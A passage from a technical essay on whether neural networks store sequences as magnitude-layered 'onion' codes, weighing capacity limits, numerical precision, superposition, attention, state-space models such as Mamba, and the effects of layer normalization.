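The nonlinear bound doesn't quite describe the onion code either. If the toy model stores a single token at second place, the vector is 0.4 times that token's direction. This vector equals both the second-place feature at full strength and the first-place feature at strength 0.4. The compressed-sensing decoder would return the first-place feature, because it favors the smaller strength. Peeling gives the right answer only because it assumes that a token is either fully in a position or absent. The bound's 31 coordinates are close to the onion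 code's 30 token directions only by coincidence.

### Bits per coordinate

Counting information avoids some of these difficulties. Each token is one of 30 symbols, so a nine-token sequence carries 9 × log₂ 30, or about 44 bits. That is 0.69 bits per coordinate at width 64 and 0.92 at width 48. Shorter sequences carry less, but a ninth of the sequences in the task have all nine tokens.

Researchers have measured how many bits per coordinate they can recover from a similar kind of memory. It comes from hyperdimensional computing, which represents data structures with long random vectors. Each symbol has its own random vector, and a program marks the symbol's position by shuffling the vector's coordinates a certain number of times. The program then adds the resulting vectors into a single memory vector. A shuffled random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so every symbol at every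 position has its own direction. The representation is therefore linear, and the overlaps between directions are random.

In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) calculated how accurately a linear readout can recover the symbols. The readout compares the memory with every symbol's vector for a given position and picks the best match. For M symbols stored in N coordinates, the average gap between the correct symbol's score and the wrong symbols' scores is √(N/M) times the standard deviation of the scores. The formula holds for several ways of choosing the random vectors.

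With nine tokens in 64 coordinates, that ratio is 2.67. For 30 symbols, the theory predicts that about 72 per cent of tokens will be recovered correctly. If the errors are independent, only 5 per cent of nine-token sequences will be entirely correct. Recovering 99 per cent of tokens would take a little over 200 coordinates, less than half of the 453 above, because the theory counts average errors and lets interference of opposite signs cancel.

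The simple readout recovers at most about 0.4 bits per coordinate with 27 symbols, and slightly more than 0.5 with much larger alphabets. Even at these maximums, it gets many symbols wrong. The narrow GRUs have loads of 0.69 and 0.92, well above both maximums. At width 128, the load falls to 0.35, below both.

These figures partly agree with the capacity explanation, but training can evidently improve on random vectors. For the mixture of lengths in the repeat task, the theory predicts that a random code of width 64 would yield a little under 60 per cent of whole sequences, whereas a linear probe recovered 89 per cent from GRUs trained without feedback. Frady and colleagues trained the input and output weights of a 1,000-unit network, keeping its random recurrent weights fixed, and saw no improvement over random vectors. The gain in the GRUs may therefore come from the gates and recurrent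 weights, which Csordás and colleagues trained as well.

Frady and colleagues also analysed memories that fade. At every step the network multiplies its old contents by a factor λ below 1, so each stored item shrinks as it ages, as in an onion code with the order reversed. They found that fading helps when the stream of inputs never ends, because it makes room for new items. For a sequence of fixed length, the simple readout recovers the most information with no fading.

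We can estimate the harm from fading by putting the toy model's factor of 0.4 into their formula, with nine tokens and 64 coordinates. The decoder recovers the strongest token almost every time, the next about 79 per cent of the time and the third about 22 per cent. For the rest, it is close to guessing. Without fading, it would recover each token 72 per cent of the time. Unequal sizes therefore make a linear code worse. They help only when the decoder subtracts each token before it looks for the next.

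Decoders that subtract what they have already recognized can recover much more information from the same memory. Communications engineers use the same idea, called successive interference cancellation or sometimes onion-peeling, to separate several senders on one channel, and it can reach the theoretical limit for such channels. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten decoders on random-vector memories of 500 coordinates. The table gives the highest rates in bits per coordinate.

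| Number of symbols | Best earlier rate | Best rate in the 2023 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

The best decoders combine subtraction with sparse optimization, the kind of joint fitting used in compressed sensing. They estimate all the symbols together, fix the most certain one, subtract it, and estimate the rest again. If a decoder instead subtracts all its first estimates at once and too many of them are wrong, the subtraction adds noise and accuracy collapses. Subtracting one symbol at a time delays the collapse and makes it more gradual.

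In these random memories every symbol has the same strength, so chance determines which one is clearest, and the decoder has to search for it. For a sequence of v symbols, the search takes up to v(v + 1)/2 rounds of decoding, and each round may take several passes. An onion code fixes the order in advance, so one pass through the sequence is enough. A small recurrent network that produces one token per step probably can't do much more decoding than that.

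The loads of the narrow GRUs are thus higher than the measured rate at which a simple readout can recover information from random vectors (0.4 to 0.5) and lower than the rate for the best step-by-step decoders (about 1.3). This is the best quantitative support for the capacity explanation, since it shows why a decoder that subtracts would have an advantage at widths 48 and 64. But the comparison is loose, because the measured rates come from memories with 500 coordinates, and shorter vectors are less predictable. Kleyko and colleagues also measured the information recovered, which can be high even when some symbols are wrong, while Csordás and colleagues counted only sequences without a mistake.

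The comparison also doesn't explain the results at width 128. The load there is below the simple readout's peak. The GRUs without feedback gave each position its own subspace at this width, but the GRUs with feedback still did not.

### Layers and numerical precision

If a network could store numbers exactly, each coordinate could hold an unlimited number of bits. Shi and colleagues calculate the limit when precision is finite. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and a decoder can distinguish values at least δ apart, then each coordinate has at most 1 + 2R/δ distinguishable values, and a vector of d coordinates can hold at most d × log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits. Any nine-token sequence would fit in 45 coordinates with two distinguishable values each, or in six coordinates with 256 values each. Even the narrowest GRUs therefore have room for the information, but the difficulty is storing it in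 a form that the network can write and read.

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks with unlimited numerical precision can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The network stores the machine's memory as a stack, a list in which one adds and removes items only at the top, and a single number q between 0 and 1 encodes all of it. To add a 0, the network replaces q with q/4 + 1/4. To add a 1, it replaces q with q/4 + 3/4. The top item is then 1 if q is at least 3/4 and 0 if q is below 1/2. Because q never falls between these ranges, a simple unit can read the top item without error. To remove the item, the network multiplies q by 4 and subtracts 1 if the item was 0 or 3 if it was 1.

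This is peeling on a single coordinate, with a scale factor of a quarter. Each new item shrinks everything stored before it, so the items come back in reverse order, whereas the toy onion model returns them in the original order. Each stored bit takes up two binary digits of q, so a stack of a thousand bits needs a number accurate to two thousand binary digits.

Real networks use far fewer. The bf16 format, common in training large models, keeps 8 significant binary digits, and fp32, the ordinary 32-bit format, keeps 24. In an onion code with γ = 0.4, each layer is 0.4 times the size of the previous one, so each layer takes log₂(1/0.4), or about 1.32, binary digits. One coordinate can therefore hold about 6 layers in bf16 and about 18 in fp32.

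Between 1 and 2, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the first token puts a 1 into a coordinate, the sixth token, scaled by 0.4⁵, or 0.0102, still changes the stored value. The seventh has a scale of 0.0041, about half the spacing, and may be lost to rounding. The ninth, at 0.0007, is lost. Removing the first token later does not recover the lost information, because the network rounded the sum when it stored it.

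By this count, a nine-token onion code should not work in bf16, but Csordás and colleagues report that their networks use such codes easily in that format. They suggest that redundant coordinates make up for the low precision, but do not establish how much such a code can hold.

Averaging could reduce the effect of rounding error. A trained network can spread each token's vector over many coordinates, each with its own rounding error. When a decoder adds up n coordinates, the token's contribution grows in proportion to n, while independent errors grow only in proportion to √n. Using all 64 coordinates would therefore make the relative error 8 times smaller. This would gain 3 binary digits, enough for a little more than two extra layers, and raise the limit in bf16 from 6 layers to about 8. The calculation assumes that the rounding errors are independent, which nobody has checked.

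Coordinates can also shrink at different rates. The onion edit that Csordás and colleagues fitted to their GRUs lets each coordinate have its own scale and decay rate. A coordinate that shrinks slowly keeps the late tokens relatively large, and one that shrinks quickly separates the early tokens clearly. A decoder can combine the two, so neither has to hold all nine layers.

Floating-point formats also help, because they keep a fixed number of significant digits whatever a number's size. bf16 can therefore store 0.0007 well if nothing larger shares the coordinate. If each token direction has its own coordinate, as in the example with tokens a and b, the ninth token is lost only if the same token also occurred early in the sequence. With γ = 0.4, a late copy is lost when it follows an earlier copy by six or more places, and nearly a fifth of random nine-token sequences contain such a pair.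 Trained token vectors probably don't align with the coordinates this neatly, but closer alignment reduces the precision needed.

In the toy model γ is 0.4, but a trained network may use another value. With γ just below 0.5, each layer would take only one binary digit, and bf16 would hold 8 layers in each coordinate.

A code with separate directions needs less precision, because all its components are about the same size. Frady and colleagues found that random-vector memories with a maximum positive and negative value for each coordinate returned the most information per bit of storage when each coordinate had 4 to 6 bits. Decoding by subtraction is more demanding. When Kleyko and colleagues capped the coordinates in the same way, decoders that subtract all their guesses at once did worse than the simple readouts they were built on. Those decoders rely on the memory being an exact sum of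 its parts, which is no longer true once the coordinates are capped. An onion code relies on the same condition, and its errors accumulate as each token is removed. Any error in removing the first token stays in the vector and interferes with tokens a hundredth or a thousandth the size of the first.

### Dropping features

A network that lacks room for all its information can also store only some of it. Sharma and colleagues studied this in their small delay-task networks. The same feature can be held in memory at several ages at once, so a longer delay uses up space just as additional features do. They call this problem temporal superposition. With d features and a delay of τ steps, the network must keep d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age apart.

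Shi and colleagues summarize how many features the networks with two hidden coordinates kept. The last column multiplies that number by τ + 1.

| Delay in steps | Features kept | Combinations of feature and age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The networks tended either to keep a feature for the whole delay or to drop it. At the delays in the table, two coordinates held between four and six combinations, so networks that had to remember for longer kept fewer features. At delays longer than three steps, the networks still kept one feature, and the number of combinations grew with the delay.

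Sharma and colleagues' networks fitted more than two combinations into two coordinates by using the readout. The expected error for a single feature includes two parts that come from interference. One arises when a single input of the wrong age reaches the output, and is proportional to the probability p that an input is present. The other involves two inputs of different ages together, and is proportional to p², so it matters much less when inputs are rare. A ReLU at the output can remove the first part, because it turns negative totals into zero. For this to work, the network has to keep inputs that are not yet due on the negative side of the readout direction, and rotate each one to the positive side when it is due. Trained networks did roughly this, with these inputs following a spiral. However, only 8 to 54 per cent of the trained networks, depending on the setting, showed the geometries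 that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

Dropping features adds much less error in that task than in the repeat task. If an input is nearly always zero, a network that ignores it makes an error only on the rare occasions when it is not. In the repeat task every position up to the end of the sequence holds a token, and a network that dropped the ninth would fail on almost every nine-token sequence, or about a ninth of all the sequences it sees. Training therefore strongly favours storing every token. Even so, the GRUs of width 48 with feedback got 5 per cent of sequences wrong, and those without it did worse. Csordás and colleagues do not report where in the sequence the errors fall, so it is unclear whether the narrowest networks failed to store the last tokens or lost accuracy throughout.

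## Whether width, attention and superposition relieve the pressure in transformers

The small GRUs had to store a whole sequence in one narrow vector. A large transformer rarely has to, because attention keeps a separate vector for every earlier token. Each vector has thousands of coordinates, and superposition lets it carry more features than it has coordinates while the next layer can still read them in one step. If this is right, large transformers have little need for onion codes.

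Csordás and colleagues are less sure. They point out that language models "operate on an enormous feature space using a relatively small residual stream", so the pressure to compress may persist at any size. They suspect that onion codes can emerge in transformers and state-space models, but tested neither.

### Attention as random access

In each attention layer, a transformer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. To update the current token, it scores each earlier token by comparing the current token's query with the earlier token's key. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by taking their exponentials and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

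Suppose three earlier tokens get scores of 0, 6 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 403 and 2.7, so the weights are 0.2, 99.1 and 0.7 per cent, and the output is almost exactly the second token's value. A different query would retrieve the first or third token just as easily. In the repeat task, a transformer can therefore output the third token by attending to the third position, without first removing the other two as an onion code requires.

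An attention layer's memory also grows with the text. In *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) put it at one number per channel for each token so far, whereas a recurrent layer's memory has a fixed size.

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025) shows how much this helps a narrow network. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small networks on associative recall, in which a network reads 32 pairs of symbols, such as A 2, C 3 and F 9, then the first symbol of one pair, and must output the second. With a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, attention networks of width 32 or more answered correctly essentially every time. If half the symbols can be answers, each answer carries 12 bits and the 32 answers carry 384. To store them all, a single vector of width 32 would have to hold 12 bits per coordinate, about nine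 times what the best step-by-step decoders recover from random vectors.

However, attention does not reduce the load to one token per vector. When Arora and colleagues corrupted the first symbol of a pair, the network failed, and when they restored the original vector at the second symbol's position, it recovered completely. The second symbol's vector must therefore have carried both symbols. At width 16, the attention networks almost never gave the right answer. Two symbols take about 24 bits, which is 1.5 bits per coordinate at width 16 and 0.75 at width 32. The narrower vectors may have been too small even for a pair, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

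Language models receive their own output as input, as the GRUs with onion codes did, but a transformer can't peel a stored vector in the same way because it never edits the vectors of earlier tokens. Each token it outputs gets a new vector at a new position. To read the second token of an onion code at some earlier position, it would have to look up the stored vector and the token it has already output, then subtract that token's contribution from the vector. For the third token it would have to subtract two contributions, and so on. Nothing rules this out, but looking up the original tokens is much simpler. A transformer would need to decode an onion code this way only if it can't look up those tokens, for example because it was trained to compress a text into one vector.

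### Width and the number of active features

We can infer less from attention about how a vector stores its other contents. A residual stream holds whatever the model has computed about a token and its context, and these features have to share the same coordinates.

The streams are much wider than the GRUs' hidden states. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives widths of 768 for GPT-2, 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B and 4,096 for a 32-layer Llama model, and *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) gives 2,560 for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models generally have wider streams. The GRUs with feedback mostly used separate subspaces at width 512, so any of these streams would have ample room if it had to store only nine tokens.

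The bounds of Garg and colleagues give a first estimate of how many features can be active at once. The estimate here assumes 4,096 coordinates and a million possible features, with the unknown constants set to one. A linear decoder can then handle k active features if the width is at least k² ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8k², so 4,096 coordinates are enough for about 17. The formula for the minimum width a linear decoder needs gives a higher limit, reaching 4,096 at about 38 active features. For a nonlinear decoder, the limit is about 545.

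Researchers use sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each internal vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, which are the active features. The autoencoders in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms* have 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, of which 59 to 141 are active on average, depending on the layer. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) covers larger ones for a middle layer of the same model, with 65,000 to a million features and 20 to 200 active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

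All of these counts exceed 17, most exceed 38, and none comes near 545. The estimate is too rough to support Csordás and colleagues, though taken at face value it implies that a language model has room for 100 active features only if something decodes them nonlinearly.

The constants matter a great deal. With the constants from the proof and a tolerance of 0.5, a width of 4,096 is guaranteed to be enough for only four active features. At the same tolerance and with a million possible features, the proof that a linear decoder needs a large width covers at most 36 active ones. Covering 100 active features would require at least 20 million possible ones, so the theorem does not rule out a linear code in the example.

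More importantly, the bounds cover the worst case, in which all the overlaps shift a reading in the same direction. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy over the inputs that actually occur can behave differently. The table compares interference, relative to a signal of 1, in the example and in a GRU of width 64, assuming random directions and equally strong features.

| | GRU, nine tokens | Language model (example) |
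|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 64 | 4,096 |
| Possible features | 270 | 1,000,000 |
| Active at once | 9 | 100 |
| Possible features per coordinate | 4.2 | 244 |
| Interference if typical overlaps all have the same sign | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Typical interference | 0.35 | 0.16 |

The language model has far more possible features per coordinate, which is the comparison behind the remark about a small residual stream. But its typical interference is less than half as large, because interference depends on the square root of the ratio of active features to width, and hardly at all on the number of inactive features.

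Inactive features matter for false alarms because there are so many of them. If a linear readout counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, each inactive feature has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing, but with a million features that makes almost 700 false alarms. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 leaves about one false alarm but misses five or six of the 100 active features. So even random directions allow a fairly good linear reading of all the features. A layer in a language model doesn't need to read them all. As Shi and colleagues note, it can use a feature without recovering its value to any set tolerance.

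The pressure looks greater when measured by the amount of information. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, or 0.36 bits per coordinate. This is about half the load of the GRUs of width 64, and just below the 0.4 to 0.5 bits that a simple readout can recover from random vectors. With 300 active features, the load rises to 0.96 bits per coordinate, slightly above that of the narrowest GRUs. These figures leave out the strength of each feature, which would add information, and ignore that some features are common or tend to occur together, which would reduce it.

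Much therefore depends on how many features are really active. Sparse autoencoders do not measure this number independently, because researchers partly choose how many features the autoencoder activates. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) describes autoencoders for Qwen 3.5 27B with a nominal 100 active features at every layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists two autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Both have 16,000 features, but one averages about 42 active features and the other about 82. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that setting the wrong number also leads an autoencoder to learn incorrect features.

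The autoencoders do provide some direct evidence for one-step reading. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders compute each feature's strength as a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, followed by a ReLU, which is about what a single neuron can do. Features read this way reconstructed at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer. But these autoencoders can only find features that one step can read, so they cannot show whether the remaining variance contains a nonlinear code.

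### The cost of unpacking a nonlinear code

Even if a residual stream is crowded, a nonlinear code helps only if it saves enough space to justify the computation needed to read it. Elhage and colleagues estimated that computation for a code that packs two numbers x and y into a single number t, with x in the leading digit and y in the remaining digits.

With Z = 3, the code is t = (⌊3x⌋ + y)/3. A decoder recovers y exactly and x to within 1/6. If x and y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 1/108. A linear code that stores one number exactly and always guesses 0.5 for the other has an error of 1/12, nine times as large. A network can't compute the rounding function's jumps exactly, but it can approximate each jump with a steep straight segment. Elhage and colleagues found that the packed code still beats the linear alternatives when these segments are 0.1 wide.

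By their estimate, building these functions from ReLU neurons takes 12 neurons for each of the Z steps. With three steps, packing and unpacking the numbers takes 36 neurons and saves one coordinate. Because later layers would have to unpack x and y before using them, the saving is worthwhile only for information that stays in the stream across many layers before a layer uses it.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to have a larger advantage over nonlinear compression in big models than in their example. Superposition works best with sparse features and many coordinates, but their example has one coordinate and two features that are always active. They call this expectation an intuition and accept that nonlinear compression might be competitive.

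Another drawback of an onion code is that peeling is sequential. A GRU removes one token at each output step. A transformer that needed all nine tokens at once could pick and subtract them one after another in successive layers, but the GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama models above have only 12, 26 and 32 layers. It could instead sort the possible vectors in parallel within one layer, but in the two-token example the number of cuts roughly doubles with every extra position. Decoding takes the least work when the model needs only the next token of a stored list, as when it recites something in order.

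### What training favours

A more efficient code is useful only if training finds it. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on next-token prediction itself pushes a model towards linear codes. A language model gives each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final internal vector for the text x, g(y) is a learned output vector for the token, and the dot is the weighted sum used by a linear probe. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is therefore f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)).

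Suppose a text leaves open whether the next word refers to a man or a woman, and that the odds are the same for royalty as for everyone else. A well-trained model must then satisfy

f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = f(x)·(g(woman) − g(man))

for every such text. The two differences can differ only in directions that the vectors for these texts do not use. Apart from those directions, "female" has a single direction in the output vectors, whatever else the word means.

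This argument works only if the odds match exactly, which is rarely guaranteed in real language. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. When a text settles whether the next word refers to a woman, the model should give the wrong word a probability of zero. Finite vectors can't make the probability exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the two words' output vectors. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under a simplified loss with the text vectors held fixed, gradient descent also turns this difference towards the direction that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair of words that differ only in this concept, so all the differences come to point the same way. Linear codes emerged in simulations, and some of the theory's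 predictions held in the language model LLaMA-2.

The argument does not depend on the architecture, so it is a weaker reason to expect no onion codes. The GRUs of Csordás and colleagues also had a softmax output and learned by a form of gradient descent. An onion code is compatible with both because the network only has to output the outermost token now, and a linear readout can find that token. The theory restricts how the final vector represents the next token, but not what the network stores for later.

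Elhage and colleagues give less formal reasons to expect linear features in the middle layers. A neuron that matches its input against a pattern responds more strongly the better the match, so a layer naturally outputs linear features. And if a feature always has the same direction, what a later layer learns about it in one context carries over to others. These reasons are plausible, but they also apply to GRUs, and at width 64 the GRUs with feedback learned an onion code although a largely linear one was available. Transformers differ in that many layers read the same residual stream. Each of these layers would have to unpack an onion code or rely on an earlier layer to write the unpacked features back, which would use up the space that the code had saved.

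### State-space models and hybrids

The case from attention does not apply to state-space models such as Mamba, which read a text while keeping a memory of fixed size, called the state, in each layer. In simplified form, each new token xₜ changes the state h by

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ.

Here Aₜ sets how much of the old state survives, and Bₜ determines how the layer writes the new token. *Sequential Token Merging* (2025) applies the rule repeatedly to express the state as a sum over all the tokens so far, each multiplied by every decay factor since it arrived. In Mamba these factors lie between 0 and 1, so each token's term shrinks as more tokens arrive. If every A were 0.4 and every B were 1, three tokens would have scales of 0.16, 0.4 and 1, which is an onion code with the last token outermost.

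Trained models show this decay. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a token's influence on the output of a state-space layer falls at least exponentially with distance. It also reports an exponential fall in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and during training. When asked to retrieve a false statement hidden in a long document, Mamba-Codestral-7B did better if the statement was near the end than near the beginning, whereas the position made little difference to Mistral-7B, a transformer. In another test, Mamba classified images read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Adding noise to the last 32 pixels cut its accuracy from 67 to 13 per cent, while noise in the first 32 cut it only to 66 per cent.

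Decay alone does not make an onion code, because the positions must also share the same token directions. Mamba's state is a table, and the layer writes each item along a direction that depends on the item's content, so a later token can select an item by its direction, whatever its size.

The best evidence on how the state stores items comes from *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), in which Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues trained Mamba models on associative recall with several questions per sequence. The state looked like noise, but multiplying it by matrices built from the model's weights recovered a table of which symbol went with which. The model had added up the pairs along nearly perpendicular directions, as in superposition, and a linear operation could read them.

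Koren and colleagues also derived how large the state must be for recall to work. If it has to work for every possible list of pairs, the state must grow with the square of the number of pairs, ignoring logarithms. If it only has to work with high probability, the state must grow in proportion to the number of pairs. Trained models' accuracy followed the average-case formula closely in simplified linear versions, and up to a fitted constant in the full model. This is a further reason not to rely on the worst-case bound for language models.

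A fixed state can hold a lot. In the experiment with 32 pairs, Arora and colleagues found that Mamba gave the right answer an average probability of 90 per cent at width 256. Based, a hybrid that alternates a fixed-state form of attention with layers that mix neighbouring tokens, reached 99 per cent at width 128. DeltaNet, another fixed-state design, reached about 85 per cent. Hyena reached at most 30 per cent, and H3 failed almost completely at every width. Hybrids that also include some ordinary attention layers can access earlier tokens directly, so their fixed states should be less likely to need to hold a whole sequence.

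A model can also fail to recall an item when its state isn't full. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a name to look up before showing them a phone book. The models could have ignored every other entry, but they still did badly on long lists. Marking the right entry with an extra word more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. Multiplying the write gates for the ten digits of the target number by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100 per cent or close to zero. The size of a write therefore determines how well these states retain an item, but there is no evidence here that it labels the item's position.

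None of these studies tested for an onion code. Yarden and colleagues used linear probes to read one relevant item, not an ordered list. Arora and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the onion study, swapped whole vectors between runs, which shows where information is but not whether direction or size carries it. Parnichkun and colleagues propose a measure of memory use that counts independent directions, so it would count a channel once even if it held nine tokens at nine different scales. Associative recall requires retrieving items in any order, which an onion code is poorly suited to.

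Mamba could probably learn an onion representation in principle. The toy onion model has the right form, because it adds each token to a linear memory at a changing scale. The write strength has to fall along the sequence for the first token to be outermost. A GRU can lower it because its gates depend on the previous state, but Mamba computes its gates only from the current token's vector, so earlier layers would have to put the token's position into that vector. A direct test would be to train narrow Mamba models on the repeat task, with and without output feedback, and apply the onion edit to their states.

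## What layer normalization does to information held in magnitude

Layer normalization looks like an obstacle to an onion code. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) makes a common argument that repeated normalization might encourage networks to represent features as directions, because normalization preserves directions. Braun also cites the onion code as evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis. But that code was found in GRUs, which do not have layer normalization in their standard form, so it cannot show how normalization would affect an onion code.

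The argument applies only to a vector's overall norm, which normalization hides from the layer that reads the vector. Normalization preserves relative magnitudes, which are all that an onion code needs.

### The formulas

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, give both formulas. For a vector h with d coordinates h₁, …, h_d, RMSNorm computes

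output i = wᵢhᵢ / r, where r = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε).

Layer normalization first subtracts the mean μ of the coordinates:

output i = wᵢ(hᵢ − μ)/σ + sᵢ, where σ = √(((h₁ − μ)² + … + (h_d − μ)²)/d + ε).

Training sets the gains wᵢ and the shifts sᵢ, which are the same for every input. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose we ignore ε and multiply every coordinate by a positive number α. In RMSNorm, r grows by the same factor, so αhᵢ/(αr) is still hᵢ/r. In layer normalization, the mean becomes αμ, each difference becomes α(hᵢ − μ) and σ becomes ασ, so α cancels again. A layer therefore receives the same input if the vector is multiplied by ten before normalization.

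The constant ε matters only for very short vectors. If a typical coordinate has size 1 and ε is 0.00001, a common setting, ε changes the output by 0.0005 per cent. But when a network has peeled a nine-token onion code with γ = 0.4 down to its last token, a typical coordinate is only 0.0007. The divisor r is then about 0.0032, and the output is a fifth of its standard size.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes layer normalization, before the gains and shifts, as three geometric steps. The first removes the component along the uniform vector (1, 1, …, 1), the second scales the rest to length 1, and the third multiplies the result by √d. RMSNorm skips the first step, so it doesn't delete a fixed direction as layer normalization does. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*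 (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) confirmed this on 14 models with their weights reset to random values. All nine models with layer normalization had a missing direction where the formula predicts, and none of the five with RMSNorm did.

Losing one direction out of thousands has little effect. Gupta and colleagues also found that the vectors in seven language models already have, on average, almost no component along that direction, the uniform vector.

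Layer normalization can destroy much of the information held in magnitude when the network is very narrow. In the two-coordinate example with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), it turns (1.16, 0.4) into (1, −1), and does the same to every vector whose first coordinate is larger. The eight stored sequences are mapped to only two outputs, from which only the first token can be recovered. RMSNorm keeps all eight distinct, moving them from a straight line to an arc of a circle in the same order. The best linear probe does no better on the arc than on the line, even though a straight cut can cross an arc twice. It still gets six of the eight sequences right for the second position and five for the third.

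The collapsed version is still enough for peeling because each step needs only the strongest token. The layer doesn't read the later tokens, but they remain in the residual stream.

### Peeling a normalized vector

With more coordinates, layer normalization and RMSNorm treat an onion code nearly the same way. Let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1, each with coordinates that average zero, so that subtracting the mean changes nothing. The table gives the strength of each token after normalization, leaving out the gains, the shifts and the factor √d.

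| Stored vector | Length | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + 0.4b + 0.16c | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.4b + 0.16c | 0.43 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.16c | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the length is √(1² + 0.4² + 0.16²) = 1.09, and dividing the three components by it gives 0.92, 0.37 and 0.15. Their ratios are still 1 to 0.4 to 0.16.

Once a is removed, the readouts for b and c are 0.93 and 0.37, almost exactly what they were for a and b before. The readout for the outermost token stays above 0.91 however many tokens remain, provided they are all different. A layer could therefore use the same cut-off at every step, regardless of how many tokens it had already removed. The toy onion model had to track its current scale in a separate number, whereas normalization rescales automatically, at least for reading.

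*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proves more generally that layer normalization maps any fixed feature direction to another fixed direction and divides the feature's coefficient by σ, which depends on the whole vector. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) compared the directions of feature vectors computed with and without taking normalization into account. The cosine of the angle between the two versions was never below 0.998, so they differed by less than 4 degrees. These findings fit both an onion code and an ordinary linear one, because an onion code's token directions are also fixed.

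When the vector also holds other information, the shared divisor shrinks the onion code. Gupta and colleagues found that the residual stream grows longer from layer to layer, as each layer adds its output. If other features make the stream ten times as long as the onion code alone, the three tokens' magnitudes after normalization are only about 0.09, 0.04 and 0.015. Their ratios are unchanged, but a given amount of interference after normalization does more damage.

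### Subtracting from a stream that keeps its scale

Peeling also requires subtraction, and here normalization creates a difficulty. In the common pre-norm design, each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the original:

new stream = old stream + layer(normalized old stream).

If one stream holds a + 0.4b + 0.16c and another holds ten times that vector, the two are identical after normalization, so the layer adds the same output to both. Removing a exactly would require subtracting a from the first and 10a from the second. Exact peeling is therefore possible only if the layer has some access to the stream's absolute scale.

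How accurate must that knowledge be? Suppose the layers subtract a, then 0.4b, as if the scale were 1, while the true scale is s. After the first subtraction the stream holds

(s − 1)a + 0.4sb + 0.16sc.

The next token, b, is strongest as long as s − 1 is less than 0.4s, so the true scale may be up to 67 per cent larger than assumed. After the second subtraction, c must be stronger than the same leftover, (s − 1)a, and the margin falls to 19 per cent. For nine different tokens, the margin is 0.07 per cent. If the true scale is smaller than assumed, the subtraction leaves a negative amount of a, which could cancel a later copy of the same token.

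Whether real streams have a predictable scale depends on which tokens one includes. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that the standard deviation of the stream varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. Gupta and colleagues report that vector length varies widely among tokens in the same layer, and that normalization reduced this variation by a factor of 10 to 100. The exceptional tokens may explain part of the difference between these two findings. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector reaches a length of about 3,600, several times that of most others. An ordinary token's scale may be predictable enough to peel two or three layers, but a margin of 0.07 per cent would require much more accurate prediction.

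A layer could avoid the problem by leaving the stored code unchanged. It could compute a peeled version from the normalized vector and write that version into unused directions, at a size the layer controls. This would use up some of the space that an onion code is supposed to save.

### How length becomes direction

A layer can't read the stream's length directly, but the length still affects what later layers read. Suppose the stream is a vector along one axis and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 1. This turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees and a stream of length 10 by about 6 degrees. The next layer therefore receives a different direction in each case, even though the first layer received the same normalized input.

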